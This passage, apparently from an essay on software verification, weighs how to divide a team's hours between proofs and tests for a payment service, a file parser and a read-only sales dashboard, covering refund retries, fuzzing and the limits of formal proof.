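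The service can still pay twice. Suppose a customer deposited $50 and the service asks the bank to refund all of it. The bank sends the money, but the connection fails before its reply arrives, so the service doesn't record the refund. When the service tries again, `refunded` is still zero and the precondition still holds. The customer receives $100, even though the proof is correct. An idempotency key would let the bank recognise the repeated request. To check that the key works, the team needs a test that drops the bank's reply. Faults like this are why the table gives the payment service more hours for tests than for proofs.

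The parser is smaller, but attackers can choose its input. A fault that ordinary files would trigger once in a billion times may be triggered every time by an attacker, as the 156-byte ZIP file did in Lean's runtime. Weighting faults by normal use would therefore underestimate the danger. The parser also meets the conditions that practitioners set for proof, because its file format has a written standard and its code is self-contained and seldom changes. De Moura lists parsers among the first software to verify.

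The team should begin by fuzzing the parser overnight, which takes little human time, and have the agent repair whatever crashes. It can then turn the same fuzz test into a no-crash theorem, as Anthropic did. Philipp needed about six hours of supervision for a proof that an encryption module has no run-time errors, so ten hours is a plausible allowance for the parser's proof. To check that the parser also reads files correctly, the team can compare its output with another parser's on many files and spend the hours budgeted for tests investigating any differences. If the agent writes the parser in a language that already prevents memory errors, the proof is less useful and some of its ten hours should go to these comparisons.

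The dashboard gets no proof. A wrong total could mislead readers, but they can compare it with the accounts, and correcting it takes minutes. Somebody should check a few figures by hand and ask a colleague to try the page. The team can also spend a few minutes giving the dashboard a database account that can only read sales totals, so that no fault in the dashboard's code can change an order or expose a customer's address.

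Stolze and Strässle's interviews support this difference in treatment. One practitioner said that nobody may need to understand a short-lived prototype's code line by line, while a change to a database's structure requires a precise understanding of every statement. If someone added a refund button to the dashboard, the dashboard would become part of the payment service and need far more than ten hours.
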